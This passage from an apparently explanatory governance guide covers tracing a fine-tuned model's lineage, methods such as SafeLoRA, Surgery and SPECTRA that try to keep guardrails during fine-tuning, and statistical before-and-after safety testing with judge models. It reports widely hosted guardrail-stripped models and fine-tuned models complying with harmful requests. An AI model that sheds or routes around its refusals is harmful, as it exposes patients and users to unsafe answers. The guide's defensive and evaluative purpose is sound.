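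The most important part for a buyer is a notice near the end that the safety results apply "only to this specific release". Under the notice, anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update the card or replace it with new evaluations. They may refer to the original card but not copy it. So if a supplier fine-tunes a model and passes on the developer's safety results, those results describe only the starting model.

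This rule is stricter than current practice, and the evidence supports it. Li and colleagues tested medical versions of one Llama model and found that they ranged from fairly safe to very unsafe. A reader could not have told from the original model's card how safe any of them was.

The card is only a proposal, and developers would fill it in themselves. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that some developers would disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits as a partial remedy. The card also has no field for a file fingerprint, so a reader can't match the card to a particular file.

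The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies, addressed that problem in May. Its list of minimum elements for an AI inventory includes each model's version, producer and fingerprint, the model it was derived from, the kinds of training it has had, and security controls such as input and output filters. The list is voluntary and was written for cybersecurity, so it covers less about how a model answers harmful requests. A team could take the safety questions from Chae's card and the identification questions from the G7 list.

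The G7 agencies also tell whoever compiles the inventory to write "unknown" if a version or fingerprint is unavailable. Governance teams should require the same, because an empty box might mean that the supplier made no merges or that nobody asked, and later readers won't know which.

### Models with their guardrails removed

Gaps in a model's history matter more because so many altered models are in circulation. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their guardrails. In May, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that over 6,000 models on the site had one such label, "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024.

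An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), gathered 8,608 uploads but used a different search method, so its total doesn't belong in the same trend. The 20 altered models it tested complied with unsafe requests far more often than the unmodified models, which complied 19.2% of the time. Such searches depend on names and labels that uploaders choose, so they can easily miss an altered model with an ordinary name.

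Hugging Face doesn't ban all models without guardrails. As Stokel-Walker explains, its policy prohibits models designed for purposes such as breaking into computer systems, but a model without guardrails isn't necessarily designed for that. In early October, the company took down one model marketed for cyberattacks and left others up. So if a supplier found a model on a well-known site, that is no evidence that the model still has its guardrails.

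An altered model could enter an organisation without anyone intending harm. A supplier building a medical product might get tired of a model that refuses ordinary questions about doses, and switch to a version that answers everything. An engineer might download a compressed copy because it fits the available hardware, without checking which model the uploader started from. Someone merging several models could include an altered one as a small part of the result. In all these cases the product would have the supplier's name on it and would probably do its everyday work well, since removing refusals usually leaves a model's other abilities almost intact. None of the studies above measured how often this happens.

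Suppliers can also be wrong, or dishonest, about what they built on. In June 2024, a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model. A file fingerprint can't uncover this kind of copying, because any further training changes the fingerprint completely. Comparing the weights is more revealing, because fine-tuning usually changes them so little that they still closely resemble the parent model's.

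Bin Adil and Aamir built software that uses this resemblance. It compares a sample of a model's weights with samples from 37 known models, which takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. The cosine similarity between a compressed copy of a Mistral model and its original was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 published models with well-documented origins, the software identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and made no false matches.

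The software can also estimate the recipe of a merge. In the earlier example, the merged weight of 0.26 lies 30% of the way from 0.20 to 0.40, which recovers the second parent's share:

α = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.3

With real models, the software finds the shares that best fit about half a million sampled weights at once. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares.

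A technical colleague could use such a tool to check a supplier's account, but the result would answer only part of a safety reviewer's question. The tool was tested on a small set, sometimes can't distinguish between two closely related parents, and can't detect that a model learned from another model's answers. The bigger problem is that an altered copy of a model would probably match the original almost as well as a legitimately fine-tuned version does. The tool could therefore confirm that a product comes from the family the supplier named even if its guardrails had been lost.

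### An example: the health service's record

Suppose, here and in the later steps of the review, that a health service buys an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. Patients write about appointments, test results and medicines, and occasionally about an overdose or thoughts of suicide. A member of staff reads every draft before sending it. The supplier fine-tuned an open-weight model with 8 billion weights on the service's old correspondence, then installed it on the service's server.

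The governance team is made up of a senior nurse, a data protection officer and a manager. After a meeting with the supplier, they have this record:

| Item | Entry | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Safety-trained chat model, 8 billion weights, version 2.1 | Supplier |
| Source of the supplier's copy | **Unknown** | |
| Later training | One run in September 2026, on 9,000 patients' messages with staff replies | Supplier |
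| Adapter | Rank 16, now merged into the main weights | Supplier |
| Merges with other models | None | Supplier |
| Compression | From 16 bits per weight to 4, after training | Supplier |
| System prompt | Version 3, dated 12 October 2026 | Supplier and the service's IT staff |
| External filters | One for patients' messages and one for drafts, both on | Supplier, by remote access |
| Fingerprint of the installed file | Calculated by IT staff on 2 November 2026 | |
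| Fingerprint of the file the supplier tested | **Unknown** | |

The record shows that the supplier can switch off both filters remotely, so the team asks for written notice of any change. It also shows that two groups can edit the system prompt, so the manager makes one person responsible for approving new versions.

Without a fingerprint of the tested model, the team can't tell whether the supplier's safety report describes the installed one. The supplier's staff can't remember whether they ran the safety test before or after compressing the model. If they tested the 16-gigabyte version, nobody has tested the 4-gigabyte file that now drafts replies to patients. The supplier may also have corrected something after the test and installed the newer file. The IT staff's fingerprint of the installed file will let them detect any later change, but they have nothing from the test to compare it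 with.

Because of the other gap, the team can't tell whether the model still had its guardrails when the supplier began training it. The engineer remembers downloading version 2.1 from Hugging Face, but not from whose page, and has since deleted the original file. It was probably the developer's own copy. If it was an altered one, the model had already lost its refusals before the supplier's training began.

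The team can still compare the assistant with the developer's official release to see whether the assistant is less safe, but that wouldn't show whether the training or the download was responsible. If the training weakened the guardrails, the supplier could repeat it with a method that protects them. If the downloaded copy already lacked guardrails, repeating the training on it would give the health service another model without guardrails.

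## Fine-tuning a model while keeping its guardrails

A supplier can try to protect a model's guardrails before, during or after fine-tuning, and can put filters around the finished model. The supplier may call any of these measures "safety-preserving", but their results in published tests range from good to barely any effect. In one comparison, a well-known defence left a model far less safe than ordinary training did. A reviewer therefore needs to know which method the supplier used and how this model behaved afterwards.

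### Choosing and screening the data

A supplier can start by removing harmful examples from the training data. Wang and colleagues found that general-purpose filters miss many of them. Criteria written for the field can find more. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on an online consultation site. The criteria included harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis and misinformation. Only 27.68% of the doctors' answers counted as relatively safe. A health service's own letters may be more careful, but the service should have a sample scored before a supplier trains a model on them.

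The team then tested automatic selection on a pool of 25,000 exchanges. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten 20,000 of the answers to make them safer, and the other 5,000 were original high-risk answers. Software adjusted the weight given to each example so that a model trained on the pool would still do well on separate answers that clinicians had checked. The researchers kept the 80% of examples with the highest weights. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 69.3% of the test questions safely when trained on the selected examples, compared with 57.3% when trained on the whole pool. Its score for medical answer quality was also higher, at 19.0 out of 100 compared with 15.1.

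Selection may not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers dropped a fifth of the pool at random, the share of safe answers still rose to 62.9%. They also used only one random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences. Because their main results leave out the starting models, it isn't clear whether selection kept the models as safe as they were or only reduced how much safety they lost.

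Other selection methods limit how far training changes the model's behaviour on prompts that the supplier chooses, called reference prompts. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, look for the training examples that help most with the task while keeping an estimate of this change within a budget b:

½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ b

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and F is a matrix that records how strongly each change would affect answers to the reference prompts. If the answers are 25 times as sensitive to changes in one direction as in another, the budget allows a change only a fifth as large in the more sensitive direction, because the estimate grows with the square of the change.

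In a medical experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell by 3.8 points with this method and by 6.9 points with randomly chosen data. The model also learned less medicine, with exam accuracy rising by 1.5 points instead of 3.3. The reference prompts tested bias and truthfulness, so the experiment provides no evidence about refusals. A supplier using this kind of method should say which behaviours it chose to protect.

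### Mixing in safety examples

Suppliers can also add safety examples to the training data. According to an early survey, *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a small number of them could make a fine-tuned model much safer without making it less useful. Shi and colleagues have since measured the effect of different proportions, using this loss:

L = s × L(safety data) + (1 − s) × L(task data)

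The task data was 50,000 unscreened medical exchanges. The Llama model gave safe answers 38.0% of the time when trained with no safety data, 42.7% when safety data made up a quarter of the training data, 55.6% when it made up half and 74.7% when it made up all of it. The quality of the model's medical answers changed little, with the highest score, 21.3, at a half, compared with 19.9 for task data alone. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model followed the same pattern.

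Even when safety data made up a quarter of the training set, the Llama model's share of safe answers rose by less than five percentage points. A supplier's statement that it mixed in safety data is therefore of little use without the proportion.

The type of example matters too. Most of Shi's safety data was careful answers to ordinary medical questions, whereas SafeHold, the defence for fine-tuning services described earlier, trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A model could learn to be cautious about diagnoses and still explain how to poison someone. But too many refusal examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. For a product like the health service's assistant, a supplier would probably need both types, plus harmless questions that sound dangerous, paired with proper answers.

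### Gentler training

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings often cause the damage that people blame on fine-tuning itself. In their tests, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 16% when they chose a better learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights), number of updates and number of examples per update. Adjusting these settings is the simplest measure because it requires no extra data or software.

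A low learning rate can also stop the model from learning its task. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on school maths, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. With ordinary training at the lowest of three learning rates, the model gave unsafe responses 14.8% of the time and scored 47.7% on maths. At ten times that rate, the figures were 27.6% and 64.7%. At a hundred times, they were 43.2% and 8.7%, the worst results on both measures. A supplier could make a model look safe by hardly training it, so the reviewer should see the task results as well as the safety results.

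### Limits on what training can change

The paper that described shallow alignment proposed a more targeted limit. Because refusals depend heavily on their opening words, the training software can penalise changes to the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens and leave the later ones freer to change. *AsFT* (2025) instead penalises weight updates that depart from the direction in which safety training moved the weights.

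Liu and colleagues compared these methods with their own, Surgery, which acts on attention heads. These are the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Many heads concentrate on a single token, usually the first. Surgery penalises heads that do this more for harmful answers than for refusals. The results at the middle learning rate were:

| Method | Unsafe responses, clean data | Maths accuracy, clean data | Unsafe responses, 10% harmful data | Maths accuracy, 10% harmful data |
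|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1% | 67.2% | 27.6% | 64.7% |
| First-token limit | 13.5% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 67.6% |
| AsFT | 15.0% | 50.5% | 16.1% | 68.2% |
| Surgery | 5.5% | 69.4% | 8.9% | 68.5% |

The first-token limit and AsFT helped a lot when some of the data was harmful but hardly at all when it was clean, which is the more common situation for an honest supplier. AsFT also lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points when the data was clean. Oddly, adding harmful examples removed this loss, so the method may simply be sensitive to its settings. At the highest learning rate, AsFT was the only method that kept the model good at maths.

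The first-token limit did worse at labelling the sentiment of short texts. It reduced unsafe responses only from 34.2% to 29.3%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 87.8%. A label is only about a word long, so a limit on the first tokens probably restricts most of what the model has to learn. The method seems a poor choice for a product that sorts messages into categories.

Surgery did best, but its own developers ran the comparison. At the lowest learning rate, it reduced unsafe responses to 1.5% but left maths accuracy at 19.4%. *Safety Anchor*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues more broadly against restricting a model's internal workings, because large models have so much redundancy that harmful training can produce the same behaviour in another way. This objection matters most when somebody is trying to remove the guardrails, and less when a company trains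 on its own letters.

### When a defence does harm

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, also from ICML 2026, compared several defences on models fine-tuned with entirely harmless data. The starting model had an unsafe response rate of 4.5%. After fine-tuning, the rates were:

| Training method | Medical data | Financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
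| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representation of the text during training so that the model learns to withstand such disturbances. It calculates the disturbances from the loss on the training data. The researchers attribute the 99% to these disturbances, which push the model towards harmful behaviour instead of away from it when the data contains no harmful examples.

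Han and Takahashi classify Vaccine as a way to harden a model during safety training, before any customer fine-tunes it. The ICML comparison therefore used it outside its original setting. A supplier fine-tuning on harmless data could easily do the same with a familiar-sounding method. The abstract doesn't identify the model or the judge, so a reviewer shouldn't treat 99% as Vaccine's usual result, but the result does show that a defence can make a model less safe than having no defence.

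The researchers' own method compares the model with a frozen copy of the starting model throughout training. It finds the small disturbance that would move the model's answers furthest from the copy's, then trains the model to stay close to the copy despite it. An extra penalty protects the layers that tend to drift most. After training on computer code, the unsafe response rate was 2.5%, and the model solved 78% of a set of programming problems, compared with 72% after ordinary training. These results are good, but the abstract gives no over-refusal rate.

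### SafeLoRA: correcting the adapter afterwards

SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, edits a finished adapter without any more training or data. It needs the weights of the safety-trained starting model and of the base model from which the developer made it. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, the method treats the difference between the two as a record of what safety training changed:

V = W(safe) − W(base)

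SafeLoRA then takes the adapter's update to the same matrix, ΔW = BA, and calculates its projection, the part of the update that lies along the directions in V. It compares the two using cosine similarity. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged.

A toy model with only two weights makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose the base weights are (1.0, 1.0) and the safe weights are (1.6, 1.8). V is then (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. Set the threshold at 0.5 and consider two possible updates:

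- **Update (2, 1).** Its overlap with V is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so its projection is 2.0 × V = (1.2, 1.6). The update's length is 2.24, and the similarity is 2.0 ÷ 2.24 = 0.89. SafeLoRA keeps the update.
- **Update (2, −1).** Its overlap with V is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so its projection is (0.24, 0.32). The similarity is 0.4 ÷ 2.24 = 0.18. SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection.

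The replacement has a length of only 0.4, so the second update loses more than 80% of its length and much of what the adapter had learned about the task. Real matrices have many directions instead of one, but the trade-off is the same.

SafeLoRA's comparison measures whether an update lies along the line between the base and safe models, but not which way it points. In the toy model, an update of (−0.6, −0.8) would return the weights to (1.0, 1.0) and undo the safety training completely. SafeLoRA would still keep this update, because it lies exactly along V and therefore equals its own projection, giving a similarity of 1. V also includes changes unrelated to safety, because developers teach the model to follow instructions between the same two versions.

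Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA on four models. For each task, they picked out the most accurate SafeLoRA version and the safest one. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-weight models, with task accuracy first and the rate of harmful answers second:

| Model and task | Ordinary adapter | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school maths | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
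| Llama, science | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen, science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

On school maths, SafeLoRA more than halved the Llama model's harmful answers and lowered its accuracy by less than one point. On science, it made the Qwen model both less accurate and less safe, whichever version the researchers chose. A supplier who says "we applied SafeLoRA" has therefore not shown that the model is safer or that it kept its accuracy.

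### Restoring refusals without retraining

Researchers can also strengthen the refusal direction in a model that has already lost some of its refusals. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take this direction, r, from the starting model and build it into the fine-tuned model's weights. If a matrix used to produce the output h, it now produces:

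h′ = h + α × (rᵀ Π h) × r

The number α sets the strength of the change, and Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active when the model processes harmful requests. The term in brackets should therefore be large for harmful requests, pushing the model towards refusing, and small for harmless ones, leaving the answer almost unchanged.

The method, called SPECTRA, reduced the unsafe response rate of a medical Llama 2 model from 28.8% to 11.6% on medical requests. For a finance version of Google's Gemma 2, the rate on financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. Both medical models kept their scores on tests of medical knowledge. However, the unsafe response rate of a finance version of Llama 2 fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and the Gemma finance model lost five points on a reading test. Chhabra and colleagues also had to tune the method separately for each model, and all the models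 are old.

False refusals rose by no more than 1.3 percentage points, but the test used 1,000 everyday instructions, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. Questions from worried patients about maximum doses would be a much harder test.

Han and Takahashi developed a similar patch, which engineers extract once from a safe starting model and attach to models derived from it as a small, removable adapter. In eight versions of a small Llama model, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, compared with 55.8 for the official safety-trained model. However, three of the eight got worse on an average of safety, cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability. In Qwen models with 27 billion weights, the patch improved safety by 5.6 points but worsened the over-refusal score by 7.6.

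The team also tested an earlier method, SafetyLock, on the small Llama models. It raised the safety score by 5.8 points but worsened the over-refusal score by 13.8. The size of all these effects is uncertain, because Han and Takahashi's three judge models all gave the same label to only 22.4% of the answers. When some of the judges were used alone, the patch appeared to reduce safety instead of improving it.

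### Another round of safety training

The supplier can also repeat some safety fine-tuning at the end. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that training on a single safety example fully restored the safety of five models without making them less useful, regardless of how many harmful examples had caused the damage. This is surprising but plausible, since damaged models still recognise harmful requests and mainly need to relearn to refuse them.

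If one example can bring refusals back, they are probably also easy to remove, and a later update with new customer letters could do so. The supplier should therefore repeat the safety training after every update, so that it is always the last training the model receives. Each repair also needs its own entry and fingerprint in the lineage record.

### External filters

A filter can block harmful answers even when the model has lost its own guardrails. If the model gives unsafe answers to a share u of harmful requests and the filter catches a share c of those answers, the share that reaches the user is:

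u × (1 − c)

In the earlier example, fine-tuning on customer-service letters raised a model's unsafe response rate from 3% to 15%. A filter that caught 80% of the unsafe answers would bring the product's rate back to 0.15 × 0.2 = 3%. A test of the whole product would then show the same 3% rate as before fine-tuning, even though the model itself had become five times as likely to answer unsafely.

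Filters' catch rates vary a lot with the type of request, and Llama Guard 3 missed most of the persuasive requests in the test by Zhao and colleagues. Filters are designed to detect recognised kinds of dangerous content, so they may well miss an overconfident diagnosis in a polite letter. A supplier can also damage a filter by fine-tuning it to suit a customer, because a filter that is a language model can lose its safety training just as the main model can.

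A filter can also block too much. The health service's filter for patients' messages might stop a message from someone who has taken an overdose. When it flags such a message, it should withhold only the automatic draft and send the message straight to a member of staff.

### What a reviewer can learn from each measure

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and selecting data | Which examples the supplier removed, and by what criteria | That training on the rest will leave refusals intact |
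| Mixing in safety examples | Which behaviours the supplier tried to preserve, and how much data it used | That the model stayed safe on other kinds of request |
| Lower learning rate | That the supplier tried to avoid needless damage | That the model is safe, or that it learned its task |
| Limits on first tokens or weights | Which changes the supplier restricted during training | That harmful behaviour did not develop in another way |
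| SafeLoRA | Which updates the supplier replaced, and at what threshold | That the updates it kept are safe |
| Restoring refusals without retraining | How much one set of weights improved after the repair | That harmless but sensitive questions still get answers |
| Further safety fine-tuning | That the supplier repaired the model after its last task training | That the repair will survive the next update |
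| External filters | How much harmful output the whole product blocks | Whether the model still has guardrails of its own |

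## Testing guardrails before and after fine-tuning

Somebody still has to test the finished model, whatever a supplier does to protect its guardrails. In a before-and-after test, testers run the same safety test on the starting model and the fine-tuned one, then compare the results to see whether the fine-tuned model is less safe.

Testers choose the requests, send them to both the original and the fine-tuned model under the same conditions, label each answer as safe or unsafe, have people check some of the labels, and compare the results. The supplier's engineers will probably run the software, but a governance team can follow every step and do some of the work itself. The team won't find much official guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left out both refusal testing and the interpretation of results from its best-practice document on automated evaluations.

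### Choosing the requests

Researchers publish collections of test requests, called benchmarks. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from threats to unqualified medical advice. Even a medical product needs testing on a general benchmark like this, because training on one subject can weaken refusals in others.

General benchmarks contain few dangerous requests specific to a field, so the test should also include requests written for the product's intended use. To make their 1,100 medical requests, Li and colleagues had language models draft candidates. People with a medical background then removed the implausible and duplicate ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% of the final requests include a professional excuse, such as needing the information for a toxicology report. Staff at a health service could write similar requests based on messages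 they have received.

Some requests call for a careful answer instead of a refusal. Shi and colleagues used a benchmark of 466 short questions from patients. Their judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted scores of 1 (a refusal or redirection to safe help) and 2 (general information with suitable warnings) as safe. A test that counted only refusals as safe would have marked many good answers as failures.

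The governance team should keep some of its requests secret from the supplier until the test. Otherwise the supplier could train the model on them, deliberately or not, and the result would be weak evidence of how the model handles similar requests.

### Running both models under the same conditions

Both models should get the same requests, system prompt and settings, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, and as the temperature rises, it picks less probable ones more often. The test should use the same temperature as the product.

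At temperatures above zero, the same model can give different answers to the same request. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada measured how much this variation matters. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two collections of harmless general instructions. They did every training run five times, each with a different random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices, and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. Together with a further experiment, these runs produced 150 versions to test on SORRY-Bench.

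In the most extreme case, Llama versions trained on the same data with the same settings complied with 73% to 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the random seed. Repeated tests of a single version also gave different results. One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, then wrote the abuse when the researchers sent the request again.

Both models became so much less safe after training on either dataset that random variation didn't hide the change, though it could easily hide a smaller one. For example, the Llama versions were less safe on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that researchers who had trained only one version might have found the opposite. A supplier should therefore run its tests several times on the version it will install, and test again if it later retrains the model, even if it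 uses the same data and changes nothing else.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and these versions were safer on average than the original. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added safety measures. Partway through, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark requests about promoting political beliefs. They dropped those requests and continued. An organisation that plans to test a model through a provider's interface should probably tell the provider first.

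The health service should compare its installed, compressed model with the developer's full-size release to see whether the installed model is less safe. To find out whether compression contributed to any difference, an engineer could compress the developer's release the same way and test that too.

### Labelling the answers

Testing two models on 500 requests produces 1,000 answers, and running the test five times produces 5,000, so most testers use a judge model to label them. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both models, some of those mistakes cancel out in the comparison. But fine-tuning changes how a model writes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become less accurate on models other than the one they were checked on.

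Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same Canadian institute as Fraser's team, found an extreme example. Two of the five datasets in their 80 training runs taught models to answer with a single letter or with "True" or "False". Some models then answered harmful requests in the same way. When the researchers asked one of them for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder, it replied only "FALSE", which the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled unsafe.

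These mistakes can make a model look much more dangerous than it is. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of the 4-billion-weight Qwen model had an unsafe response rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. The 8-billion-weight model's rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Many of the answers counted as unsafe were meaningless, so these figures don't measure how much the guardrails weakened.

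The researchers recommend reporting perplexity alongside the safety results. This is a measure of how unlikely a text looks to another language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and P is the probability the other model gives each token, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 0.25, and 100 if every token has a probability of 0.01. A sharp rise in perplexity after fine-tuning suggests the answers have become garbled. A governance team without the software can get much the same warning by reading twenty answers.

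The choice of judge can reverse the result. For the smallest Llama model, Llama Guard 3 flagged less harmful content after the fifth pass through the training data than after the first, while a judge that measured compliance showed the model complying more often. A report should name the judge and give the judge's exact definition of "unsafe".

A percentage also doesn't measure how bad the unsafe answers are. The GPT-4o-mini versions that Fraser's team trained complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, but one version wrote a threat to kill somebody for voting, and the original had produced nothing similar. Somebody should read the worst answers as well as count the unsafe ones.

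### How well judges agree with clinicians

Published agreement rates for medical answers look fairly good. Five clinicians checked 480 answers for Shi and colleagues without knowing which model had written them, and their labels matched the judge's 88.8% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

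The observed agreement is a, and e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 in this study, which implies that e was about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Agreement ranged from 82.5% to 97.5% depending on which fine-tuned model had written the answers. Each figure comes from only 40 answers, so chance may account for part of the range. In the study by Li and colleagues, the judge matched human labels of whether an answer was unsafe in 91% of 200 sampled answers. That is respectable, but a judge that is wrong 9% of the time can measure a change of a few percentage points only roughly.

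Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's mistakes better than a single agreement rate. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, compared a small OpenAI model with three physicians at spotting overconfident answers given without enough information, using 66 answers to medical questions. The model flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe (a sensitivity of 1.00), but it also flagged about 27 of the 60 safe ones (a specificity of 0.55).

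If p is the true unsafe response rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the rate that the judge reports will be about:

s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

If this judge labelled the answers of two models that actually gave unsafe answers 2% and 9% of the time, it would report rates of about 46% and 50%. Both models would look very unsafe, and the difference between them would shrink from 7 percentage points to about 4. When unsafe answers are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the judge wrongly flags only a modest share of safe answers.

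The same study tested whether a more cautious prompt would reduce overconfident answers. The reduction was 24.7 percentage points based on the small judge's labels and 13.1 points based on Claude Sonnet 5's labels for the same answers. Both sets of labels showed a reduction, so the direction of the change was more trustworthy than its size.

Judges can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four judges from different companies accepted between 66% and 84% of 50 answers as suitably cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%. The other clinician accepted 70%, so disagreement between doctors explains part of the gap. Judges also tended to favour models made by their own company. This bias probably matters less when testers compare two versions of one model, but it could mislead an organisation choosing between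 developers.

Both studies are small, and Afrasyab founded the company that funded the first. Still, they give good reason not to assume that a judge's mistakes always make a model look worse, or always make it look better.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges identified explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Giving the judge a better definition of safety may not solve this. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their labels when the definition differed from the one they had learned in training. For example, a health service might consider a polite answer unsafe because it fails to send someone to hospital, but the judge might keep accepting such answers.

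Narrow questions may be easier for a judge to answer. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators assessed 3,864 specific points about medical answers and agreed on 95.4% of them. One model wrote all the answers, so the result may not apply to other models. But "Does the answer tell the patient to get emergency help?" is probably a better question for a judge than "Is this answer safe?"

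### Having people check the labels

A governance team can check labels without technical training. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the judge labelled it. In Shi's study, two clinicians labelled each answer independently, and a third decided when they disagreed.

The sample should include answers that the judge labelled safe, since otherwise reviewers won't find the harmful ones it missed. Reviewers should also read every answer it labelled unsafe if there are few enough. If a single judge may be unreliable, a second one can help to choose the sample, because the answers that the two label differently are likely to include many of the mistakes.

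Human reviewers make mistakes too. Afrasyab had to discard one physician's work on a set of 90 answers. The physician had labelled 87.8% of them unsafe, compared with 5.8% of an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. Reviewers whose labels differ a lot should discuss some examples and agree on a definition of "unsafe" before labelling the rest.

### Comparing the two models

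Suppose the health service's team has 500 harmful requests, some general and some medical. The starting model answers 10 of them (2%) unsafely, and the fine-tuned model answers 45 (9%).

Another 500 requests of the same kinds would give slightly different rates, so each result needs a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with it. A common formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

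[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96. The interval is 1.1% to 3.6% for the starting model and 6.8% to 11.8% for the fine-tuned one. The two intervals don't overlap, which suggests that the difference is real.

Because both models answered the same requests, the team can also look at what happened to each request:

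| | Fine-tuned model unsafe | Fine-tuned model safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Starting model safe | 40 | 450 | 490 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The 455 requests with the same label both times say nothing about whether the model got better or worse. Of the 45 that changed, 40 became unsafe and 5 became safe. If fine-tuning had made no overall difference, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

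(40 − 5) / √(40 + 5) = 35 / √45 ≈ 5.2

Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unusual if only chance is at work. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 5 about once in 13 million tries. The estimated increase is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.4 to 9.6.

NIST, the US standards agency, has used more elaborate statistical models to estimate the uncertainty in 22 language models' scores on three benchmarks. The simple calculation is enough for one comparison of this kind, and a manager can check it with a calculator. But it accounts only for chance, so the statistic would look just as convincing if the judge had wrongly flagged 30 of the fine-tuned model's answers because of their style. It also doesn't show whether 9% is acceptable, which depends on the pass mark the team sets.

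### How many requests are enough

A model that sometimes gives unsafe answers can still pass a test with no failures. If its true unsafe response rate is p, the probability of seeing no unsafe answers to n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 3% of the time would pass a 100-request test without a failure about once in 21 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures in n requests, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is about 3 ÷ n, or about 0.6% for 500 requests.

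Small tests are also worse at detecting a change. If the health service had used 100 requests and got the same proportions, 8 responses would have become unsafe and 1 would have become safe. McNemar's statistic would be only 2.3, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The team would have reason to worry but much weaker evidence to show the supplier.

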